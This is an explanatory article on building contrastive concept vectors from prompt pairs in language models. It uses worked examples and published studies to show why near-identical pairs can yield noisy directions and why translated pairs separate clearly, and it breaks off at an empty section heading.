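# Choosing prompt pairs for contrastive concept vectors, and why near-identical pairs can give noisy directions

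## What is a contrastive concept vector, and how is it computed from prompt pairs?

A contrastive concept vector is a list of numbers representing the direction in which a language model's internal activity shifts when a text has some property, such as being in French, being true or flattering the reader. Researchers compute it by running the model on prompts that have the property and prompts that lack it, then subtracting the second group's activity from the first's. They use the vector to detect the property in new text, or to push the model towards the property while it writes. The vector also includes any other difference between the two groups, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

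Those prompts usually come in contrastive pairs, with a positive prompt that shows the concept and a negative prompt that doesn't, or that shows its opposite. The two prompts can differ a lot or very little. *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* (Huang, 2024) uses a language-switch pair, the question "How to plant flowers in my garden?" and its French translation, "Comment planter des fleurs dans mon jardin?". Every word changes, but the meaning stays the same. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses collections of true and false statements, including "Paris is in Italy". Pairing that statement with "Paris is in France" gives a factual edit, where changing one word makes a true statement false.

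A factual edit of this size also produces a near-identical pair, one whose prompts differ by a word or a few tokens. But near-identical pairs need not involve truth. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), which studies how language models forget their prompts, includes a scene that begins "It was raining in Paris today", a second version with snow instead of rain, and a third in French. The same sentence can therefore be used to make either type of pair.

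### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta), and that list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, write the step from layer l to the next, for the token at position i, as

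hᵢˡ⁺¹ = hᵢˡ + Att(hᵢˡ) + MLP(hᵢˡ + Att(hᵢˡ))

The formula leaves out some rescaling that real models do. Att stands for attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It computes a weighted mix of information from other positions and adds the result at position i. MLP is a small neural network that works on each position separately.

Models of this kind produce text from left to right. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the model as taking all the previous text and predicting a distribution for the next token. Attention at a given position can therefore use only that position and earlier ones. If it could use later tokens during training, the input would already contain the right answer to each prediction. The MLP processes each position separately, so at every layer a token's hidden state depends only on that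 token and the ones before it.

In the Paris pair, the hidden states at "Paris", "is" and "in" are therefore identical in both prompts, and the hidden states differ only at the country name and any tokens after it. In the garden pair, they differ from the first word onward.

### From prompts to a vector

In EasySteer, a software framework for steering (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), the negative prompts can be either opposite to the concept or unrelated to it. People write the pairs by hand or fill in a template. For example, the toolkit described in *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) can take two phrases such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate", put each into the same instruction, and repeat this over a few hundred sentences. Either side can be labelled positive. Huang made English the positive set and French the negative one; for a difference of means, swapping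 the labels only changes the vector v to −v.

Next, the researcher runs the model on every prompt. One pass through the layers yields all of a prompt's hidden states, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. The researcher then has to choose which layer and token to take the hidden state from.

Researchers don't agree on which layer to read. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, Im and Li found that steering grew stronger up to the middle layers, around layer 13, and then weakened. They also compared four places to read within a layer, and the residual stream tended to work best. Zhao and colleagues used a deeper layer, layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning that later layers capture complex concepts better, and Huang used every layer at once. Most of this work reads the last token in the prompt, the only one whose state can depend on the entire prompt, though this choice has side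 effects.

Each pair has now given two activations, hᵢ⁺ from the positive prompt and hᵢ⁻ from the negative one, where i now counts pairs and no longer positions. Subtracting gives the pair's difference vector, and averaging over all N pairs gives the concept vector:

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

This is the difference-in-means vector. Im and Li prove that, of all single vectors, adding this one to the negative activations leaves the smallest average squared distance to their positive partners. The result follows directly from the fact that a mean always minimises average squared distance, but it shows exactly what the method optimises.

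Two other ways of getting a direction from the same activations are common. The first principal component of the difference vectors is the direction along which they are most spread out. Siddique and colleagues measure spread from zero, so their component is the unit vector w with the largest sum of squared projections (w·dᵢ)². Im and Li describe a centred version, which measures spread around the average difference vector. Neither version determines the sign of the direction, so Xu and colleagues choose the sign that gives the positive prompts the higher average projection.

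A linear probe is a classifier, usually a logistic regression. It learns weights w such that 1/(1 + exp(−w·h)) is close to 1 when h is a positive activation and close to 0 when h is a negative one. The concept vector is w.

### What the pairing changes

The formula for v looks as if it depends on which positive prompt goes with which negative one. It does not. A sum of differences is a difference of sums, so

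v = (h₁⁺ + … + h_N⁺)/N − (h₁⁻ + … + h_N⁻)/N

and the mean of the paired differences equals the mean of the positive class minus the mean of the negative class. Shuffling the negatives among the positives changes the order of addition in the second sum and nothing else.

A made-up example with two numbers per hidden state shows this, and it also shows what does depend on the pairing. Take three questions, each in French (positive) and English (negative):

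| Topic | French | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Baking | (4, 5) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Cycling | (5, 9) | (3, 8) | (2, 1) |

The average difference is (2, 1), which is also the French mean, (4, 5), minus the English mean, (2, 4). If we instead pair the French gardening question with the English baking question, French baking with English cycling, and French cycling with English gardening, the differences become (1, −3), (1, −3) and (4, 9), but their average is still (2, 1).

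Shuffling the pairs changes the principal component. With the original pairs, the version measured from zero points along (2, 1), about 27 degrees above the horizontal; after the shuffle it points about 72 degrees above. The centred version does not exist for the original pairs because three equal difference vectors have no spread around their mean, as Im and Li point out for this idealised case. After the shuffle, it points along (1, 4), the step from gardening to baking and from baking to cycling, so it captures topic instead of language.

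Pairing also affects anything measured on the individual differences. The shuffle leaves v unchanged but raises the average squared distance between a difference vector and v from 0 to 34. The original pairs would therefore pass a check of how well they agree with one another, and the shuffled pairs would fail it.

So difference-in-means depends only on which prompts are in each set, not on how they are paired. If we replace the English cycling question with a second English gardening question, also at (1, 0), the English mean moves to about (1.3, 1.3). The concept vector becomes roughly (2.7, 3.7), which is the old (2, 1) plus two thirds of the topic step (1, 4). The vector now points partly from gardening towards cycling, and we couldn't detect this from the arithmetic alone. Writing prompts in pairs is a convenient way to prevent this, because each topic then appears once in each set.

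Published work computes the vector both as a difference of class means and as an average of pair differences. *Finding features in transformers*, a preliminary study of how models respond to small pushes, uses class means over thirty matched prompts per class, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* averages the difference vectors from pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant situation than the other. By the identity above, the two methods are the same calculation. Linear probes can also be trained with or without the pairing. Zhao and colleagues train theirs on the separate activations, which doesn't use the pairing, while *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* trains one on the pair differences.

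### Detecting and steering

To detect a concept, one takes the dot product of a new hidden state with the vector. A high score suggests that the concept is present. Siddique and colleagues offer three options: the average score over all tokens, the score at the final token, or the highest score at any token. They demonstrate the method with a vector for hallucination (a model stating false or made-up things) and five pairs of true and false sentences, one of which places the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then in Rome. The false sentences score higher than the true ones, especially at the wrong words, but five pairs are too few to test the method properly.

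Steering adds the vector v to the model's hidden states h while it generates text, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Siddique and colleagues steered Mistral 7B Instruct with a vector computed from 500 sentence pairs about race, then tested it on 50 prompts written to draw out racial stereotypes. GPT-4o rated the answers for stereotyping on a scale from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.1 to 2.2 with steering, and to 5.0 when the prompt instead asked the model to be fair and unbiased. Steering vectors do not always beat prompting, though. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested two Gemma-2 models on AxBench, their benchmark for steering and concept detection, and found that prompting steered better than every other method they tried.

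The made-up example shows why the two uses should be scored separately. Take the dot product of each activation with v = (2, 1). The French questions score 7, 13 and 19, and the English ones score 2, 8 and 14. These ranges overlap, so no threshold separates the languages, even though adding v to any English activation gives exactly its French counterpart. Along the direction (4, −1), every French question scores 11 and every English one scores 4, so a threshold separates them perfectly, but adding a multiple of (4, −1) to an English activation never gives its French counterpart. A linear probe trained on these six points would tend toward (4, −1), because it is trained only to separate the languages.

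*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* found something similar in a real model, Llama-2-7b-chat, when it compared several ways of finding a direction for pleasantness. Logistic regression sorted the test pairs best, with about 83% correct, but in the later layers its direction steered the tone of generated text significantly worse than the other methods did. The paper's explanation is that the regression relies on accidental correlations, which help with sorting but have little effect on the output. That may well be right, but the example above suggests a more benign explanation, that a probe can tilt away from the concept's direction because this cancels out variation in topic.

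A vector can also steer a model when a readout fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied mean-difference vectors taken from worked examples in a prompt, across 12 tasks and six models. The vectors could steer the model in cases where the logit lens could not read out the relevant information, although Nadaf had expected steering to fail there too. The logit lens runs a mid-layer hidden state through the model's output step to see which words it favours. This differs from taking a dot product with v, so the result bears only loosely on detection as defined here, but it is evidence against treating a failed readout as proof that a vector will not steer.

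## Why can two nearly identical prompts give a noisy difference?

Running the same prompt through a language model twice should produce the same hidden states. Chatbots vary their answers mainly because they sample, picking each word at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, and computing a concept vector involves no sampling. Small numerical differences still occur on shared servers because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which affects the order of addition. With an identical batch, every pass gives exactly the same numbers.

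Noise in a difference vector is whatever the vector contains besides the intended concept. It doesn't come from randomness in the model, since running the same pair again gives the same vector. A pair about Paris and a pair about Tokyo give different vectors because the prompts within each pair differ in more than the concept. Averaging over pairs shrinks the noise that varies from pair to pair, but it doesn't remove a confound, which is an unintended difference that every pair shares.

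### What one changed word does at each token

The prompts "Paris is in France, according to the guidebook" and "Paris is in Italy, according to the guidebook" differ only in the country name. A token's hidden state cannot reflect edits later in the prompt, as *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) also notes, so the difference vector is zero at every token before the country name. Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt includes these zeros, which shorten the difference vector but don't change its direction. If the two prompts run in batches of different sizes, however, rounding can leave tiny differences where there should be none. Rescaling every difference vector to the same length would then enlarge these rounding errors to the size of a real signal.

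At the country name, the difference mostly reflects which word is there. "France" and "Italy" have different embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model starts from, so they differ even before the first layer. Later layers add what the model has learned about each country, such as its language, food and neighbours, so whether the sentence is true is only one of many things that contribute to the difference.

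Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, measured how quickly this information about the word fades. Linear probes were trained to recover a digit in a maths question from the hidden states of Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers up to four times. On the digit's own token, the probes were always right. One token later, they were right about half the time, and only early in the first run through the layers. From three tokens after the digit onward, they did no better than guessing.

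The words after the country name are the same in both prompts, so their embeddings cancel. Any difference there has to arrive through attention. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, write the attention update at position i as a sum over every position j up to i, and over the attention heads a, the parallel units that make up an attention layer:

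Att(i) = Σₐ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ Vⱼ⁽ᵃ⁾ W⁽ᵃ⁾

Here α is the weight that head a gives to position j, V is a vector computed from the hidden state at j, and W converts the result back into the form of the residual stream. In the first layer, the V vectors available at the comma after the country differ between the two prompts only at the country's position. If a head gives the country's position a weight of 5%, about 5% of the difference in V reaches the comma. Changing the country can also slightly change how much the other words contribute, because the weights must sum to one. Later layers can amplify the difference that reaches the comma.

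Merin found that changing one digit in a prompt left only a small difference at the last token. Merin made 137 families of prompts from 77 maths questions, each with ten copies that differed only in one digit. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten copies was 5 to 7% of the spread between different questions. Merin then added an irrelevant sentence about benches in a nearby park. Varying the number of benches gave 3 to 6%, and varying their colour gave 4 to 6%, so these irrelevant details had about as large an effect as a number the answer depends on.

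The difference at the end of a prompt also depends heavily on which words the researcher swaps. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, the embeddings of the ten digits are about half as far apart as those of random words. When Merin replaced the digit with one of ten random words, an ordinary probe at the last token identified the word in 24 to 74% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 12 to 14% for the digit and 10% for guessing. Adding random numbers to the digit's embedding changed the input about as much as the word swap did, but hardly any of that change reached the last token.

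### Why the pairs disagree

A second pair, "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Peru", also goes from true to false, like the Paris pair. But France and Italy are European neighbours, while Japan and Peru are separated by an ocean and differ in language, climate and cuisine. If the model represents truth as a direction, both difference vectors should contain some of that direction, mixed with geography that they don't share. In a set of fifty pairs with different word swaps, each swap brings in its own set of word meanings.

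Near-identical pairs are especially likely to give a difference that mixes the concept with the other meanings of the swapped words. Close matching cancels only what the two prompts have in common, which is everything outside the edit.

Chen and colleagues give some indirect evidence that factual changes scatter in this way. They compared hidden states for prompts that differed only in one passage, which held either a rule for the model to follow or evidence for it to use. They computed the ten directions that best captured the differences in half of the samples, then measured how much of the differences in the other half those directions captured. Ten random directions would capture about 0.2%. The computed directions captured far more for both kinds of passage, so the differences share some structure, but they were strongly concentrated when the rule changed and more spread out when the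 evidence changed. The experiment replaced whole passages, so it doesn't show how much the differences from changing a single word would scatter.

### A simple model of signal and noise

A simple model shows how much this disagreement matters. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and real hidden states are messier. Suppose that each pair's difference vector is

dᵢ = s·u + nᵢ

where u is the true concept direction, with length 1, and s is how far the concept moves the hidden state. The vector nᵢ is the noise specific to pair i. It has a root-mean-square length of σ (the square root of its average squared length), it points in a random direction, and it is independent of the noise in every other pair. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so the noise hardly overlaps with u or with the noise from other pairs.

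In the average of N pairs, the concept part still has length s, while the noise shrinks to about σ/√N. We can measure the accuracy of the concept vector v by its cosine similarity with u, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(v, u) ≈ s / √(s² + σ²/N)

The cosine similarity between two individual difference vectors is

cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) ≈ s² / (s² + σ²)

The table works through two cases and then adds a confound of length 1, at right angles to the concept, to the second case.

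| Signal s | Noise σ | Confound | Agreement between two pairs | Accuracy with 50 pairs | Accuracy with 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | none | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 6 | none | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

In the second row, any two difference vectors look almost unrelated, yet 50 of them give a usable direction and 500 give a good one. So when pairs disagree, the researcher can still get a good concept vector by using more of them. Multiplying s and σ by the same number doesn't change the result of either formula, so a tiny difference between two prompts is a problem only if its noise is large relative to the signal. If the ratio s/σ halves, the researcher needs four times as many pairs for the same accuracy.

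Adding more pairs can't remove a confound. If the confound is as long as the signal and at right angles to it, the accuracy can't rise above 1/√2, or about 0.71. The confound also raises the agreement between pairs slightly, from 0.03 to 0.05, because they now have two things in common. So good agreement shows that the pairs share something, but it may not be the concept.

The identity of the swapped words can act as noise or as a confound, depending on how the prompt pairs are chosen. If each prompt pair swaps a different pair of countries, the difference between the countries varies, and averaging over many prompt pairs shrinks it. If every true statement ended in "France" and every false one in "Italy", the difference between France and Italy would be a confound, and the vector would mostly represent the two countries. Researchers can also make word identity cancel out, for example by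 using each country equally often in true and false statements.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a similar model on artificial data. They built activations from a known concept direction plus a random selection of other features, computed the difference-in-means vector, and compared it with the true direction. They also computed a signal-to-noise ratio:

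SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The ratio is the squared length of the concept vector divided by the sum of the variances of the positive and negative activations. It had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the recovered direction. The average cosine between individual difference vectors and their mean did almost as well, at 0.90. The number of other active features mattered much less, with a correlation of −0.33, and the overlap between features hardly mattered.

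They then tested six real models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. There the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which they defined as how quickly the model's preference shifts towards the desired answer as the steering gets stronger. This supports the idea that steering works better when the data give a cleaner direction, but it is only a correlation, and all the tests used multiple-choice questions. In the artificial data, only the concept differed systematically between the two classes, so the high correlation with accuracy is not evidence about pairs that share an unintended difference.

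Their ratio also has a drawback for matched pairs, because it counts variation within each class as noise even if that variation cancels in every pair. In the earlier made-up example about gardening, baking and cycling, the three difference vectors are identical, so there is no noise in the sense used here, but the ratio is only 0.22 because the topics are far apart. When the pairs match closely, the average cosine between the difference vectors and their mean is the better guide, and in that example it is 1.

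Under this model, the average vector also gets shorter as it gets more accurate, because averaging more pairs removes noise that added to its length. Its expected length is about √(s² + σ²/N). With s = 1 and σ = 6, that is 2.1 for 10 pairs, 1.3 for 50 and 1.04 for 500. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this pattern: as the number of examples grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank but steering improved. The paper concludes that researchers should collect more examples instead of looking for pairs that are as different as possible, and that measures of separation predict steering poorly. The second conclusion conflicts with Bhattarai and Alhanai's results. Leftover noise explains why a longer vector can be a worse one, but it doesn't settle how well measures of separation predict steering.

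Real datasets also seem to differ in how noisy they are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. The match generally improved with sample size, but faster for some datasets than for others.

### What close matching gains and what it costs

Near-identical pairs give a small signal, but the argument for using them is that they also remove a great deal of noise. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) makes this argument for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each hidden state contains a lot of information about its sentence, but most of it is the same on both sides, so subtraction leaves mainly the grammatical difference. The paper slightly overstates this by saying that everything else is guaranteed to cancel. The shared words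 cancel, but the edited word can change how the model processes the words after it, and those changes remain in the difference.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) applies the same reasoning after the model has run. It pairs each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts. The two activations are likely to share much token-level information, so subtracting one from the other should leave the difference in context. Several positive activations can be paired with the same negative activation, so the choice of pairs affects the average, unlike in one-to-one pairing.

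Merin's digit experiment shows how much matching can help. An ordinary probe on Ouro-1.4B's activations at the last prompt token identified the digit in only 15 to 23% of cases. Merin then subtracted from each activation the average over its family of ten near-identical prompts. The same kind of probe, trained on these differences, identified the digit in 92 to 97% of cases on questions it hadn't seen in training. Each digit had a small effect on the hidden state, but the effect was roughly the same whatever the question was about.

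More data did not make up for the lack of matching. With 45,249 training questions and no matching, the best probe for the larger Qwen2.5-7B reached 52%, while the matched version reached 86% on the same test questions. Merin attributes this to questions varying a lot along the directions that encode the digit. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation between questions was 6.5 to 11.7 times as large along those directions as along an average one, so the digit accounted for at most a few percent of the variance there. In the model above, unmatched prompts leave σ very large, and subtracting a near-identical prompt removes most of it.

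Merin also tried subtracting one near-identical prompt instead of the average of ten, which is much closer to an ordinary contrastive pair. Across four models, the probe still identified the digit in 65 to 90% of cases. This is strong evidence that near-identical pairs are not always noisy, but the task suited them because Merin was looking for the identity of the changed token, which a near-identical pair preserves. That same information would be noise for someone looking for a truth direction.

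A good direction can still do poorly at detecting its concept in new prompts. Merin's matched probe needs variants of each test question, which aren't available for an ordinary new prompt. When Merin built a decoder from the average effect of each digit in the matched prompts and applied it to single prompts, it was right in only 12 to 26% of cases across the four models, because the new prompts contained all the variation that matching had removed.

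In the same model, suppose loosely matched prompts express a concept strongly (s = 2) but also differ in topic, length and style (σ = 20). With 50 pairs, the accuracy is 0.58. Close matching might halve the signal to 1 but cut the noise to 6, which raises the accuracy to 0.76 because the noise falls by a larger factor than the signal. If the researcher then makes the edit even subtler, and the signal falls to 0.5 while the noise stays at 6, the accuracy drops to 0.51, lower than with the loose pairs.

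Matching therefore helps as long as most of the noise comes from outside the edit. It helps most when the unwanted differences are correlated with the concept. Suppose someone takes happy sentences from wedding speeches and sad ones from obituaries. The two sets also differ in vocabulary, length and tone. Collecting more speeches and obituaries won't remove these confounds, but using the same sentence with one word changed will.

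Once the topic, length and style match, the remaining noise comes mostly from the edit itself, and matching the surrounding text more closely can't reduce it. Near-identical pairs then do badly, especially if each pair swaps different words, the concept is only a small part of what those words mean, and the researcher reads a token far from the edit that carries little information about the concept. Zhao and colleagues attribute noisy vectors to nearly the opposite cause, diversity in the data. Both explanations can be right, because variation in either the topics or the swapped words can add noise.

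### A case where near-identical pairs work

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used pairs that differ only at the end, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". They tested whether a vector computed from text could steer the images a model generates, and whether a vector computed from images could steer text. They used three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which each generate both text and images one token at a time with the same weights.

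The study covered eight concepts: emotion, age, cleanness, chaos, size, distance, colour and left versus right. For each concept, a language model listed 100 subjects, and the researchers put each subject into a fixed template twice, once with each of two opposite words or phrases. They read the hidden state at the last token and averaged the differences between the two versions. For the image vectors, they generated 100 pictures per concept and used an image editor to change each picture in both directions, for example making the same person look happier and then sadder.

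They then steered each model on 20 neutral prompts per concept at a range of strengths. Another language model compared each steered output with the unsteered one and judged which showed more of the concept. Its judgments agreed reasonably well with those of human reviewers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). To score the transfer from text to images, the researchers divided the text vector's success at steering images by the image vector's.

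For every concept except left versus right, and in all three models, the text vectors had more than 80% of the image vectors' effect on pictures in at least one range of layers. In UniAR's middle layers the average was 84%. In Emu3.5 and Liquid the text vectors had a larger effect than the image vectors on average, with scores of 1.10 and 1.20, though the researchers attribute this mostly to weak image vectors in those two models. Transfer from images to text was less reliable. It averaged 74% in UniAR's middle layers, and only 32% for size across all the models and layers.

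The text vectors were also stable. When the researchers split the 100 pairs at random into two halves and computed a vector from each, the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.91 for every text vector. Under the simple model, the expected similarity between two halves of 50 pairs is s²/(s² + σ²/50), so a value of 0.91 means that σ is about 2.2 times s. At that noise level, two individual pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.17, but the average of all 100 would have a similarity of about 0.98 with the direction that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give. Since 0.91 is a minimum, most of the vectors were probably less noisy than this.

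The design explains why the noise is so low. Every emotion pair swaps the same two words, so the difference between "happy" and "sad" repeats 100 times and doesn't need to average out. The subjects vary, but each one appears on both sides and cancels, apart from any effect that "chef" or "teacher" has on how the model processes the word after it. The researchers also read the hidden state at the changed word itself, before attention can dilute the difference. These choices make s large relative to σ.

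If every pair swaps the same two words, the vector might represent the word "happy" instead of happiness. Its transfer to images is evidence that it doesn't represent only the word, because a vector that only made the model more likely to write "happy" should do little to a face in a picture. It could still represent a mixture of the word and the concept. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their pairs with less closely matched ones, so their study shows that near-identical pairs can work well, but not that they work better.

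A vector can also steer without being pure. In one control, the researchers averaged a text vector with a random direction of the same length. If they weighted the two equally, the result would have a cosine of about 0.71 with the original vector, the same as the ceiling in the confound example. The highest success rate at steering text fell only from 0.76 to 0.72, and the average across steering strengths from 0.56 to 0.50. This is a mild test, because a random direction may have little effect on the output, whereas a real confound could change it in unwanted ways.

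The left and right pairs are the exception that the model can't explain. They use the same kind of template, as in "a flower is on the left", and their text vectors passed the same stability test. Yet these vectors barely steered text in Emu3.5 and Liquid, and on images they had on average 8% of the image vectors' effect. Zeng and colleagues had expected this concept to be the hardest, because image generators are known to struggle with spatial relations. Another possible explanation is that the vectors faithfully capture the difference between the words "left" and "right" but contain little that controls an object's position.

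## Why do language-switch pairs separate so clearly?

Translating a prompt changes nearly every token but keeps the content. In a French prompt, almost all of the attention falls on French words, so even the final question mark in the garden pair, which is the same token in both languages, receives information about the language from nearly every position. A one-word edit reaches later tokens only through the share of attention they place on the edited word.

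Most of the difference between "flowers" and "fleurs" is specific to those two words, and the same is true of "garden" and "jardin", but both swaps also change the language. Translating a whole sentence therefore works like averaging over many word swaps, so the word-specific differences partly cancel. In the simple model with a signal of 1 and noise of 6, two single-word pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.03. Averaging over 20 translated words per prompt raises the similarity to 0.36, and 50 such pairs give a vector with an accuracy of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for 50 single-word pairs. The real gain is smaller because words in the same sentence share a topic, so their noise isn't independent.

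Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, start from a similar idea. They assume that the hidden states for a text and its translation differ mainly because of how the model encodes the input language. Using sentences translated into many languages, they average the hidden states over every token except the start-of-text marker, which gives one vector v for each language. They then subtract c, the average of these vectors over all languages, which stands for the shared content:

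r_French = v_French − c

To move a model from English to French, they add a rescaled version of r_French − r_English. The subtraction cancels the content vector c and leaves v_French − v_English, the ordinary difference-in-means vector.

### How models respond to a push towards another language

The preliminary study *Finding features in transformers* tested whether models are unusually sensitive to such directions. The researchers computed vectors from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell (two programming languages) and from male to female, in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They then took ten new prompts from one class and rotated the last token's activation a towards the other class at an early layer, keeping its length the same:

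a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·d

Here d is the part of the concept vector at right angles to a, scaled to length 1. When α is 20 degrees, the rotated activation has 94% of its original length along its original direction and 34% along d. The researchers measured how far this rotation moved the activation at the second-to-last layer.

For comparison, the researchers also rotated activations towards random directions and towards directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Small rotations of any kind had little effect, but the models responded to the contrastive directions at much smaller angles than to the SAE or random ones. The result held when the researchers let the activation's length change, and when they measured the change in the predicted next token instead. In a comment on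 the study, one of the researchers added that steering Qwen from English to Mandarin worked best at about 20 degrees, where about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

The male-to-female direction also drew a strong response, so the effect doesn't depend on translating every word. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, a follow-up to the preliminary study, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) computed their gender direction from near-identical pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Ten of their 33 contrastive directions went from English to another language.

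The follow-up tested whether a model is more sensitive to a concept direction than to a mixture of two. Suppose a 10-degree push along either of two directions is just enough to get a response. A push halfway between them also needs to be 10 degrees if only size matters, but larger if the model is more sensitive to the two directions themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim express this as an exponent p, which is 2 when only size matters and higher when the model is more sensitive to the pure directions.

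Contrastive directions had an average p of 2.42, so a halfway push has to be about 6% larger. As a control, the researchers averaged 30 differences between randomly paired web texts, using the same arithmetic as for a concept vector but with pairs that have no concept in common. This gave a p of only 2.05, so a consistent difference between the two sides of a pair matters, not just subtracting activations. The 2.42 average covers languages, code and other concepts together, so it doesn't show that languages stand out.

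In the follow-up, the most active SAE directions in Gemma had an average exponent of 2.28, well above the controls, but SAE directions in the preliminary study had behaved much like random ones. The two studies chose their SAE directions differently and measured different things, so both results can hold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim warn that a high exponent doesn't prove the model uses a direction as a concept. When they searched for directions with high exponents, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like concepts.

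### When a classifier and a picture disagree

Huang's 2024 experiments are an early example of English and French separating cleanly. Huang ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on sets of more than 50 English and French questions and trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell the languages apart from the last token's activations. On test questions, the classifiers were right more than 98% of the time at every layer except layer 0. The exception makes sense if layer 0 holds the embeddings, because the prompts in both languages end in the same token and attention hasn't yet added anything from earlier tokens.

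Huang also plotted the activations along their first two principal components. The languages formed clearly separate groups in the early layers, roughly 1 to 7, but the separation weakened in later layers even though the classifiers stayed accurate.

The languages can look mixed in the plot even when a classifier can separate them, because the plot shows only the two directions along which the activations vary most. Suppose topic differences give the activations a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 8 along another. Along a third, English questions lie around −1 and French ones around +1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each language. Language then accounts for about 0.6% of the total variance, so the plot shows only topic and the languages look mixed. A classifier that uses the third direction makes almost no mistakes, because the gap between the languages is ten times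 the standard deviation within each. In Huang's later layers, the languages may have stayed just as far apart while other differences between the questions grew.

A classifier can also make the separation look better than it is. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of a hundred prompts, including a random one. Huang tested the classifier on separate questions, which rules out pure memorisation, but it could still rely on a confound that the training and test questions share.

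An accurate classifier also doesn't guarantee good steering. Huang could steer answers from French to English completely, and from English to French with some English left over. For Arabic, the classifiers were again accurate, but steering produced only scattered Arabic characters and broken text. Huang attributes this to the model's poor Arabic, which is plausible because the model also struggled when a prompt asked for Arabic.

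### Some languages separate better than others

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the 28 possible pairs of English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It also tested three contrasts that don't involve language, including male versus female. The models were Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Their directions come from single words instead of prompts. Each model has an unembedding vector for every token, a list of numbers it uses to score that token as the next one. For each translated word pair, the researchers subtracted one word's vector from the other's, then averaged the differences. To check how consistent the differences were, they left out one pair at a time, computed the direction from the rest and projected the left-out difference onto it. Projections of random word pairs centred on zero, while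 those of translated pairs were mostly positive.

In Qwen3-4B, male and female words separated cleanly, most language pairs separated partly, and close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish separated more weakly. This suggests that changing the language doesn't always give a cleaner direction than a small edit. Single-word pairs lack the main advantage of translated prompts, because each pair contains only one swap and nothing averages out within it. The result therefore fits the explanation that translated prompts separate clearly because many tokens change, but Marinov and colleagues didn't test this directly by comparing single words with whole prompts.

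Longer texts separated more clearly. The researchers projected the hidden states of passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia onto the word-based directions. The two languages formed distinct groups along directions that involved French or Spanish, but overlapped along the male–female direction. The Italian–Portuguese direction also partly separated French from Spanish, even though it was computed from neither language.

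To compare the directions with one another, Marinov and colleagues replaced the ordinary dot product with

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. Dividing by the covariance keeps the few directions in which all tokens vary a lot from dominating the comparison. Under this measure, most pairs of language directions with no language in common were close to right angles. Unrelated directions in a large space tend to be at right angles anyway, so the researchers put more weight on the exceptions, which mostly involved similar languages.

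### Language vectors for in-context learning

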